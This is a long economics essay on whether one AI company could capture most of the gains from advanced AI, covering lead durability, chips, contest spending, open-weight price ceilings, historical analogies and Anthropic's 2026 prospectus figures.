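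Past leads have not lasted. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. But AI did much less of the research in those years, so this history is weak evidence about how long a lead would last if AI itself extended it.

A larger gap in ability also has to matter to buyers. If two models both keep a firm's books without mistakes, the firm has no reason to pay extra for the more capable one. Greater ability is worth much more where a small advantage decides who wins. Catalini's examples are cybersecurity, where customers will pay much more for slightly better AI, and medicine, where the first to find a drug can patent it and exclude everyone else. Most of today's wages pay for work more like bookkeeping, so a company with a growing lead would have to profit mainly from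 contests like these or from goods that do not exist yet.

### Selling the work instead of the model

An AI company can use its model in its own businesses instead of negotiating a price for it with customers. It could open a law firm rather than sell AI to lawyers, or develop drugs rather than help drug companies. It would then collect the price of the finished product. It would also reveal less to competitors, who can train their own models on the answers of a model they can buy access to.

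An AI company that runs its own law firm still faces a price ceiling. It can charge clients no more than they would gain by choosing it over other law firms, which could be using a rival's model or a free one. Moving into customers' markets is most profitable when nobody else can make the product. If only one company can make a cure for a disease, for example, patients' only alternative is to go without it.

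Catalini says AI companies are already moving into finance, health, law, design and accounting, turning some of their own customers against them. He compares them to the Pennsylvania Railroad, the world's largest freight carrier in 1876. When an affiliate of the railroad began refining oil, Standard Oil, which supplied most of the railroad's oil traffic, demanded that it stop. The railroad refused, and Standard Oil moved its freight to other lines. The Pennsylvania cut its rates to ruinous levels to attract other shippers, a strike in 1877 emptied its treasury, and Standard Oil ended up with the affiliate's assets. Standard Oil could win because it had other railroads to use, so an AI company with no close rival would be much safer from this kind of retaliation.

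A company could go further and not sell its best model at all. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model for fear of what people might do with it, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might come to do this routinely. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to an Axios report cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One option under discussion is to offer access only through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The employees are concerned about safety because they doubt that anyone can control these models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

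Whatever the motive, the company would use its best model to make discoveries or enter new markets while everyone else had only weaker ones. That would widen the company's lead. But it would also lose the revenue from its best product and have to pay for its computing some other way, which would be hard for a company such as Anthropic that has committed to buying large amounts of it. A lab could keep its best model to itself for longer if it had a rich parent company or if its discoveries began to sell quickly.

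### Chips, power and rules

A company with an equally good model can't compete if it can't get the chips to run it. Korinek and Vipra reported an early 2024 estimate that Nvidia sold 98% of the processors used in data centres. They also reported that some AI companies were making their own chips or signing exclusive deals with cloud providers. Electricity matters in the same way, because data centres can't run without it.

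Better algorithms could help the leading AI company buy up the supply of chips. If its software earns $20 from an hour on a chip and a rival's earns $10, the leader can bid $11, and the rival has to drop out. Forethought's speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that a company with a temporary lead could entrench itself by buying most of the world's AI computing. But the leader then pays $11 of its $20 to the chip's owner. If two companies have software that earns $20, they will bid the price up to almost $20, and the chip's owner will get nearly everything. Scarce chips therefore enrich AI companies only if they make the chips themselves, bought them before the price rose, or have better software than every other bidder.

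Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in August that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", because performance depends so heavily on scale. He thinks open-weight models only shift some of that power to whoever has the most computing. Catalini answers that high prices will persuade investors to build more chip factories and data centres. Chips would then protect a leading company only while building was slow or governments restricted it.

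Governments might also protect the leading AI companies by accident. Catalini argues that strict regulation would favour large labs, since only they could afford big legal and safety departments. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, the Washington Examiner accuses Amodei of wanting this, because he has called for federal powers to block frontier models that fail independent tests. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, which he says applies to revenue or training costs.

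The exemption protects small companies, but a competitor trying to undercut the leader at the frontier has to outgrow the exemption and pay for the same tests. Testing is probably cheap compared with a training run that costs billions of dollars, so it would not keep out another very large company. A limit on how capable open-weight models may be would affect prices much more. If regulators withdrew the free model worth $90 in the first example and the best legal substitute was a free one worth $60, the leader could charge $40 instead of $10 without improving its own model.

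### The claim that one company might be left

The most extreme forecast in circulation is attributed to Amodei, who may never have made it. On the *All-In* podcast in August 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker said that several people he trusted had told him Amodei said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point" (quoted in Benzinga, *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*). Baker added that he probably would not bet on it, according to a Chinese account of the exchange (瓦砾村夫, 2026, *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*).

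Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the story "completely false", and the company's communications chief called it "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but said that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of it. David Sacks, a host of the podcast and former White House AI czar, pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the quotation himself. Amodei did write that saying AI concentrates economic power is very different from saying that only one or a few companies will exist. Nobody has produced a recording or a named witness, so the remark is hearsay.

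Douglas also gave an economic reason for his disbelief. According to 瓦砾村夫, he replied that AI was the most competitive market in the world and that, if things went well, the cost of everything would fall to the cost of energy. Buyers would then get most of the gains. But he conceded that capitalism would become very strange after AGI and that companies would be different.

### Ten per cent of world output

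In *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously*, Thomas Larsen, an AI forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates Anthropic's revenue growth. If that growth continues, the company's revenue will equal a tenth of world output within a few years. People who find the argument convincing add that customers would not pay that much unless Anthropic's AI were useful in almost every industry, and that such an AI would probably be AGI.

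Kahn reports that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $65 billion in August 2026. That was up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. A tenth of world output is about $11.8 trillion, or 180 times the August run rate.

| Revenue growth | Anthropic reaches $11.8 trillion a year in |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | late 2028 |
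| 3.7-fold a year (the pace from May to August) | mid-2030 |
| Twofold a year | early 2034 |

The date depends almost entirely on whether growth slows as the company gets bigger, which it usually does. One reader of Larsen's post noted that technology start-ups hardly ever keep doubling their revenue each year after passing $1 billion. Anthropic's record is therefore very unusual, but that is little help in predicting when it will end. 瓦砾村夫 mentions a forecast of nearly $200 billion for 2028, which is less than 0.2% of world output.

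Another reader objected that the argument was circular, because any evidence that Anthropic was about to take over the economy would also be evidence that it was about to build AGI. A defender answered that revenue is useful because it measures how fast the AI is improving. That seems right, but the argument is then about how good AI will be, and it leaves open how much of the $11.8 trillion Anthropic would keep as profit. One participant in the debate thought AI only slightly better than today's could earn such sums after another decade of spreading through the economy, but he asked readers to assume a single AI lab with no competition.

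### From a temporary lead to lasting ownership

A lead that lasts a year or two would have to become something more durable if its owner was to keep most of world output. Forethought, a research group, works through this for countries before turning to companies. Today's economies grow at roughly constant rates, so a country that is eight times as large as another tends to stay eight times as large. Once AGI and robots can do all work, output can be turned into more workers, which produce more output, and growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought uses the formula

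Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Growth at any moment equals kY, so the larger economy grows faster. Take two economies that do not trade, with outputs of 60 and 40, and set k so that the larger grows at 5% a year to begin with. After ten years their outputs are 120 and 60, and after 18 years they are 600 and 100. The larger economy's share has gone from 60% to 86%. (The formula gives it infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe a limited period.)

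Trade changes the result, because countries that trade with each other grow like one economy. If America began with its present quarter of world output, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To stay ahead of such a bloc, a country needs more than half of world output at the start. Forethought thinks AI could raise America's share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable shift would give America about 70%. The country would then have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought considers the difficulty of doing so the strongest objection. Catching up is easier than inventing, and American companies would want to sell to everyone.

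Forethought gives the example of American AI instructing German workers in how to build robots with the machines they already have. A single American company selling this advice could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but if several competed, the factory owners might keep most of it. In both cases the robots would be in Germany. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that spies and leaks work at human speed. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

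A company would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Forethought puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines before a competitor caught up. Forethought generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If that capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end of the nine months.

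| Capital doubles every | Value after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| Year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Forethought estimates that capital will double about once a year just after AGI arrives. At that rate, the company would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight years while the rest of the world's capital did not grow. Forethought later came to think faster doubling was more likely, because AI might improve very quickly through software alone before the company started to build. It still judged the outcome plausible but unlikely, partly because a government would have strong national security reasons to step in.

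A company that did not outgrow the rest of the world economy could still use its temporary profits to buy assets that would keep earning after it lost its lead. If it made $10 trillion a year for three years and spent it all on existing assets, it would own 7.5% of the world's physical capital, assuming its purchases did not drive up prices. At an 8% return, those assets would earn $2.4 trillion a year, or about 2% of today's world output. The company would be richer than any in history, but still far from owning most of the economy.

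### How a race can use up the prize

If several companies see the same enormous prize, they may spend most of it on trying to win. A standard model of contests, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, assumes that each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total spending. With a prize V and n identical companies, each gains by spending more until its outlay reaches

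x = V(n − 1)/n²

so together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Two companies competing for a prize worth $1 trillion spend $250 billion each, or half of it. Five companies spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in all, and ten spend $900 billion. An extra dollar raises one company's chances mainly by lowering everyone else's, so each company's sensible decision makes the group poorer. If new companies keep entering as long as they expect to gain anything, spending approaches the full value of the prize.

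The companies' total spending can also exceed the prize, because they may be overconfident. If ten companies each believe they have a 20% chance of winning $1 trillion, each might be willing to spend up to $200 billion, and the total could reach $2 trillion. Catalini sees this pattern in the American railways, where years of overbuilding and price wars ended in the Panic of 1893, and more than 100 companies went into receivership. He cites estimates that in 1890 the railways earned their owners 3.5% a year, while the return to society as a whole was 48%.

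The money spent in an AI race goes to chipmakers, builders, power companies and researchers, and to customers when companies sell below cost to win them. The race lowers the return for investors in AI as a group, but one company can still become dominant. In the example with five contestants, the winner has spent $160 billion and holds a prize worth $1 trillion, while the other four have lost $640 billion between them. The winner can't raise its prices to recover what it spent, because the most it can charge still depends on what its customers could use instead.

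## Why might competition pass most of the gains to everyone else?

Most inventors have kept little of the value they created. In a 2004 working paper, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through cheaper and better goods.

Nordhaus used profits and productivity across the American business economy outside farming to estimate how much innovators keep, because he had no records of what each invention earned. If innovators keep what a better method saves, prices fall by less than costs, and profits rise after a burst of productivity growth. In the data, profits rose only a little. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this share shrank by about a fifth every year as others copied them. On those figures,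 an invention that saves society $100 a year earns its maker $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while society keeps saving $100 a year. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the estimate to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a minuscule part.

The 2.2% is an average over everything that made American firms more productive, including better management and many small improvements that nobody could have patented. Some inventions earned a far larger share. If AI created value equal to the world's $62 trillion wage bill, 2.2% of it would be about $1.4 trillion a year. That is more than any company has ever earned, but only a little over 1% of world output.

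Nordhaus's "alchemist fallacy" is the mistake of valuing future output at today's prices when competition will lower them. Buteau explains in a summary of Nordhaus's paper that an alchemist who learns to turn other metals into gold expects immense riches because he values his future output at today's price of gold. Once anyone can make gold, it costs about as much as other metals. Valuing AI at the world's entire wage bill is the same mistake if several companies can make AI.

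### Railways, steam and electricity

The railway returns that Catalini cites, 3.5% for the owners and 48% for society, come from Hornbeck and Rotemberg's *Growth Off the Rails* (2024). They estimate that the railways earned $285 million for their shareholders and lenders in 1890, on a network that had cost $8.1 billion. To get the social return, they added $414 million a year for more valuable farmland and $3.2 billion a year for higher productivity in the rest of the economy. The railways therefore kept about 7% of the total.

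The answer depends largely on the $3.2 billion, which is the least certain number. It is based on the assumption that without railways the American population would have been 66% smaller, because so many people would have stayed away. If the population had been the same either way, the loss of productivity would have been 5.5% of GDP instead of 26.7%. With everything else unchanged, the social return would then drop to about 17% and the railways' share would rise to about a fifth. The owners would still have kept much less than everyone else got, but a far larger share than Nordhaus's innovators kept.

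Catalini's other cases have no such accounting behind them. Cotton is weak evidence of who gained from steam. Boulton & Watt, the firm that sold James Watt's steam engine, controlled the design through a patent for decades while the price of cotton yarn collapsed, and by 1830 cotton goods made up about half the value of British domestic exports. But new spinning machines caused much of that change, and many early mills ran on water. Electricity is a better case. Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899 and almost 80% three decades later, and over roughly the same period the growth of output per worker in manufacturing rose from 1.5% a year to 5.1%. The power companies became regulated utilities selling an identical product by the kilowatt-hour, and factories got most of the benefit.

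*Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, examines six industries that needed heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chipmaking. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins or went under. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit. Cloud companies avoided this by making it expensive for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC by becoming nearly the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips. The paper notes that Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton colleague, thinks regulation held down profits in railways, power and telecoms. If he is right, these industries are a poorer guide to AI, because no regulator sets its price.

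### Why it is hard to charge much for a model

Two companies with the same bookkeeping AI would undercut each other until the price barely covered the cost of computing. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. This usually doesn't happen in real markets, but Narayanan and Kapur think the market for AI models meets the conditions for it unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier at similar cost, and customers can see from hundreds of public tests how close their models are. Data centres can also serve customers anywhere, so they don't give AI companies the local monopolies that railways had.

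The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that competition will keep AI companies' profits down, that chip suppliers hold the real bottleneck, and that for most organisations a shortage of intelligence isn't the problem. In support of the first thesis, they point out that AI models lack network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a firm that sends text to a model and gets text back can switch to another model by changing a setting, and it keeps its own data.

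*Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* (Smith, 2025) argued that investors also expected competition to limit AI companies' profits. In August 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion, against about $4.5 trillion for Nvidia, and the share prices of the big listed AI companies were only somewhat high relative to their earnings. This evidence now looks weak, because Anthropic's revenue alone grew more than sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026. Smith may still be right about profits, since revenue can grow very fast even when margins are thin.

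Imitation also erodes a lead, for example through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including Moonshot AI, of extracting 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data.

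Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, doubts that distillation can copy everything. Suppose a copied model departs from its teacher's behaviour with probability ε at each step of a task. The chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a distilled copy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in a task of 100 steps. The copy has never practised recovering from its own mistakes, because its training examples came from a teacher that did not make them. Distillation should therefore work better for answering questions than for long jobs, and customers will pay more for the long jobs. AI companies also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the best material to copy.

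A lab that wants to stay ahead has to keep spending. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent everything it earned from the scanner on staying ahead of its competitors, and by 1980 it needed a rescue.

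### Open-weight models as a price ceiling

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, and that price limits what a lab can charge for a closed model of similar quality. In the spring of 2026 the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 for the same amount.

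Prices per token exaggerate the gap, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach the same answer. Taboga also reports what it cost to run a standard set of tests on each model in July 2026.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
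| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only 29% less for the same work, and it was half as fast. GLM-5.2, the best open model before Kimi K3 came out, was far cheaper. At that time it was about five points behind the best closed model on an index where the leaders score around 60, and it cost an eighth as much as Fable 5 to run through the tests. Grok 4.5, from xAI, cost slightly less than GLM-5.2, at $640.

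Buyers were slow to switch to cheaper models. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models that performed about 90% as well cost $0.23. But by July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs had 23% of the traffic, down from 62% in January. Their traffic still grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, because total traffic on OpenRouter grew more than a hundredfold.

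Closed models have kept a much larger share of the money than of the traffic. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that they took 96% of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter in mid-2025, though that was before the big shift in traffic. Businesses may also switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's developers, who chose a service designed for switching. *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (Infobae, 2026) describes a Mozilla survey in which 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put one into a live product, against 63% for closed models. An analyst who worked on the survey blamed missing tools and support more than the quality of the models.

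*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an open model limits closed labs' prices even if nobody moves to it, because a customer who could leave can demand a discount. Traffic figures don't capture this effect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concludes that closed labs keep their pricing power for important work. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it can't show what would happen if a lab raised the price of one model while its competitors' prices stayed the same.

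Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI of a given quality falls 13-fold a year on average, but the rate varies widely. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the usual range at 5-fold to 10-fold. At 13-fold a year, the price of a given ability halves about every three months. Unless use doubles just as quickly, a lab will earn most of its lifetime revenue from a new ability in the first few months.

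The danger to an AI lab's profits is competitors who match its quality and accept a smaller margin. If the lab's costs fall as fast as its prices, its margin doesn't change. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, presents cheaper tokens as a threat to the boom, but Narayanan and Kapur think the worry is misplaced, because lower prices may bring in enough new business to raise revenue.

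### How much a short lead is worth

Open models are now only a few months behind closed ones. For each open model, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, counts the days between its release and that of the first closed model on sale that scored at least as well. Most open models since 2024 have been two to six months behind, according to his results in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI also finds an average lag of three months, using its own index. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of the leading Chinese open models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than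 Before*.

These comparisons may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag in cybersecurity, where customers pay heavily for small advantages, at six to seven months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought Kimi K3 was probably about six months behind in practice, partly because Moonshot had tested it at maximum effort, using far more tokens than its rivals used in similar tests. All these estimates leave out stronger models that labs have not released.

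Even an accurate lag in months does not say how much the lead is worth. Suppose the value of what the best AI can do grows by a factor of G each year, and a free model is L months behind. The free model then provides G^(−L/12) of the leader's value, and the leader can charge at most for the remainder:

share = 1 − G^(−L/12)

| Yearly growth in value (G) | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |
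|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| Twofold | 16% | 29% | 41% |
| Tenfold | 44% | 68% | 82% |

At the slow end, a three-month lead lets the leader charge for a tenth of the value its AI creates. At the fast end, the same lead lets it charge for almost half. Nobody has measured G. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many people keep paying for them even as open models improve. Once an open model can do bookkeeping perfectly, G for bookkeeping is 1, and the leader can charge nothing extra for it.

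The table assumes that only one company is ahead. Several closed labs are now at the same level, and they can undercut one another to prices well below these ceilings. The table also leaves out the cost of running the free model, which can be considerable. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader, so most buyers would have to rent a big open model from a host. An open model can hold down prices only if somebody has the chips to run it, and Moonshot itself ran short of computing within days of releasing Kimi K3 and paused new subscriptions.

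### Where the profit might go instead

Competition between AI labs does not guarantee that the public gets the gains. An invention usually needs complementary assets, such as chips, customers or private data, before it can earn money. When the invention is easy to copy and these assets are scarce, the owners of those assets can take much of the profit. Catalini gives the example of Sears, which used the railways to build a mail-order business. Its sales rose from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907.

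Garicano and Saa-Requejo think chip production is currently the scarcest asset. They cite SemiAnalysis, which reported in March 2026 that AI chips took up 9% of the output of TSMC's most advanced large-scale process in 2025 and would take up 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have contracts for this output that newcomers can't match in a reasonable time. TSMC and Nvidia ration their products instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies do this to help the market grow, so that they can earn more later.

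Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the gains to go to organisations that rebuild their work around AI. For example, a tax authority could already use AI to pick out suspicious returns, but it must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a more capable model hardly helps with that. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on getting hospitals to keep digital records, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in. This argument fits present-day AI better than superintelligence, which might also handle the appeals and redesign the office, though somebody would still have to give it the authority to act.

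Share prices offer some support for the idea that complementary assets matter. DeepSeek R1, an open model that seemed to have cost very little to train, came out in January 2025, and Nvidia lost 17% of its value within a few days because investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Nvidia fell by 4.6%. Two Chinese labs that sold little except models fell the most, Zhipu AI by 35% and MiniMax by 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also make good open models but have many other businesses, fell by about 1%. Taboga infers that open models move profit from one part of the industry to another, and that a company selling only a model is the most exposed. He warns that both releases coincided with earnings reports, and the second also with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

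Narayanan and Kapur accept nearly all the arguments that models will earn thin margins, but they expect the labs to avoid this by selling other products. Enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because their customers find it painful to leave. Labs already sell products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code that are harder to swap than the models inside them. An AI that worked alongside every team in a company would accumulate knowledge that nobody had written down, until the company could no longer do without it. Narayanan and Kapur say Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrongly assume that labs will keep selling only models.

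The same essay explains why labs have to try. Forecasters expect companies to invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is more than a quarter of world output. This calculation overstates the revenue needed, because net profit is what a company has left after writing off its equipment, so some of the investment is counted twice. The labs also face competition from Microsoft and Google, which can add AI to office software that customers already pay for, and much of the data the labs would need is in systems run by other companies.

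The cost of moving a single conversation to another AI provider is small and depends on when the customer switches. Providers keep recently processed text in a temporary store and charge very little to reread it. According to *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), a rival's price per token was about 20 times what the first provider charged to reread a stored history of 100,000 tokens. The rival also split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens, so moving the text cost about 28 times as much as leaving it where it was, before other charges diluted the difference. But once the first provider had cleared its store, the rival was 44% cheaper. On this evidence, customers have a reason to stay until they finish a piece of work and little reason to stay afterwards. The bigger obstacles to switching are the permissions, connections and habits that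 build up around an AI over months, but these can be overcome. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Would a technology that improves itself be different?

The historical record may be no guide to a technology that can do research, because steam engines and railways did not design their successors. Catalini and the other writers who rely on that record offer little answer to this objection. Narayanan and Kapur call a sudden leap by one self-improving lab highly implausible but leave their reasons to a longer paper. In the essay they say only that many investors and policymakers can't bet on it, which has no bearing on how likely it is. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that learning from use could give labs a lasting advantage in coding, and they treat self-improvement as the extreme case of this. They doubt labs could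 learn this way where customers keep their data to themselves, as machine-tool makers do.

Labs behind the leader can also use AI for research, which may keep the leader from pulling far ahead. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and their competitors have bought the same computers. By the AI Security Institute's measure, open models got closer to the frontier between 2025 and mid-2026, while the leading labs were already using their models heavily for coding. Self-improvement would break this pattern if the best research AI stayed inside one company and helped it much more than the next-best AI helped its rivals.

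A more worrying possibility is that self-improvement speeds up everybody's progress, which would make the same three-month lead worth more. Competition could then keep profits low only if at least two companies reached each new level at about the same time and did not cooperate on prices. Catalini adds that politics limits what a leading company can gain, because in the fields where a small lead is worth most, such as cyber defence, the important customers are governments, which can force a company to provide access or nationalise it.

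### Policies that would stop the profits from forming

Governments that want to limit AI profits could tax them, or they could try to keep the market competitive enough that large profits never appear. Antitrust authorities can block mergers between leading labs and challenge exclusive deals for chips or cloud computing. They have less power over high prices alone, because American law generally lets a company that won its monopoly fairly, such as a lab that pulled ahead through better research, charge what it likes.

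Narayanan and Kapur want action before customers become dependent on one provider. They propose common standards that let products from different companies work together, a right for customers to take their data with them, and openness about the cost of leaving. They say the American and British competition authorities have watched chips, data centres and models but paid too little attention to the products that labs build on top. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* offers a small example of such a rule. A new provider would discount the processing of a customer's old conversations if it could check a signed record of what the previous provider had already processed.

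Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle powers (rich countries without a leading AI lab, such as those in Europe) to fund an open-weight model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier. They think this would be affordable, noting that private AI investment in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States but only $12.4 billion in China, whose labs make most of the best open models. A reader objected that if models will be cheap anyway, Europe has no reason to enter a market it expects to be unprofitable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo answer that the model would be insurance in case one company locked in the market or the United States restricted access to frontier models.

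A public model offers less protection when AI progresses faster. By the formula above, if the value the leader's AI creates grows by half each year, a public model that is a year behind would limit the leader to charging for a third of that value. If the value grows tenfold a year, the leader can charge for 90% of it, so the public model does little to hold prices down when concentration is most likely. A co-author of an earlier plan for a European public AI laboratory said he had come to doubt strategies that rely on open models, because he thought Chinese ones were falling further behind.

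Preventing the profits could also weaken the incentive to fund frontier research, because investors hope to earn them. Catalini, however, believes that open models would change what gets built more than how much. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which is also a drawback if the model turns out to help people make weapons. Catalini thinks wide access favours defenders in cybersecurity but accepts that biology might be different, and there he would control equipment and materials instead of models.

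## What do AI companies' accounts and valuations show so far?

People debating whether AI labs could make money had not seen the accounts of a company that lives by selling frontier models until October 2026, when Anthropic published a prospectus for its listing on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange. The company updated the figures on 10 November. In the nine months to September it had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion, according to Observer, but very little of the loss came from making and selling AI.

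### Where the loss came from

Most of it, $94.3 billion, is an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Amazon, Google and other backers had lent Anthropic billions of dollars through notes that convert into shares. Until the notes convert, the company has to record them as debts at their current value. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion on notes that will become 1% of its shares. If investors later value the company at $900 billion, the notes are worth $9 billion. The company then reports an $8 billion loss because its debts have grown by that much on paper, although it has paid nobody and its business hasn't changed.

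The charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, because the lenders in the example paid $1 billion for shares now worth $9 billion, and that gain comes out of what the others would have owned. But no money left the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

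He also calls Anthropic profitable, and the cash figures support him. In the first half of 2026 the company collected $3.9 billion from its operations and spent only $482 million on equipment, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, is slightly worse. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half and $567 million in the third quarter, or about 4% of revenue over the nine months. (The remaining $8 billion or so of the net loss arose outside its operations.)

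Part of the difference between the two measures is that Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leaving out share-based pay and charitable donations turns the first-half loss into a profit of $1.6 billion. Staff would presumably want more cash if they got no shares, so the loss seems the fairer figure. Either way, the business was close to breaking even, whereas in 2025 it had an operating loss of $8.1 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion.

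### What a dollar of computing brings in

Computing is Anthropic's largest cost, so its profits depend mainly on how much revenue it earns for each dollar it spends on computing. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents. The table shows the three quarters since then. It uses Tully's second-quarter figures, the half-year totals in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and the third-quarter figures in finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026).

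| 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

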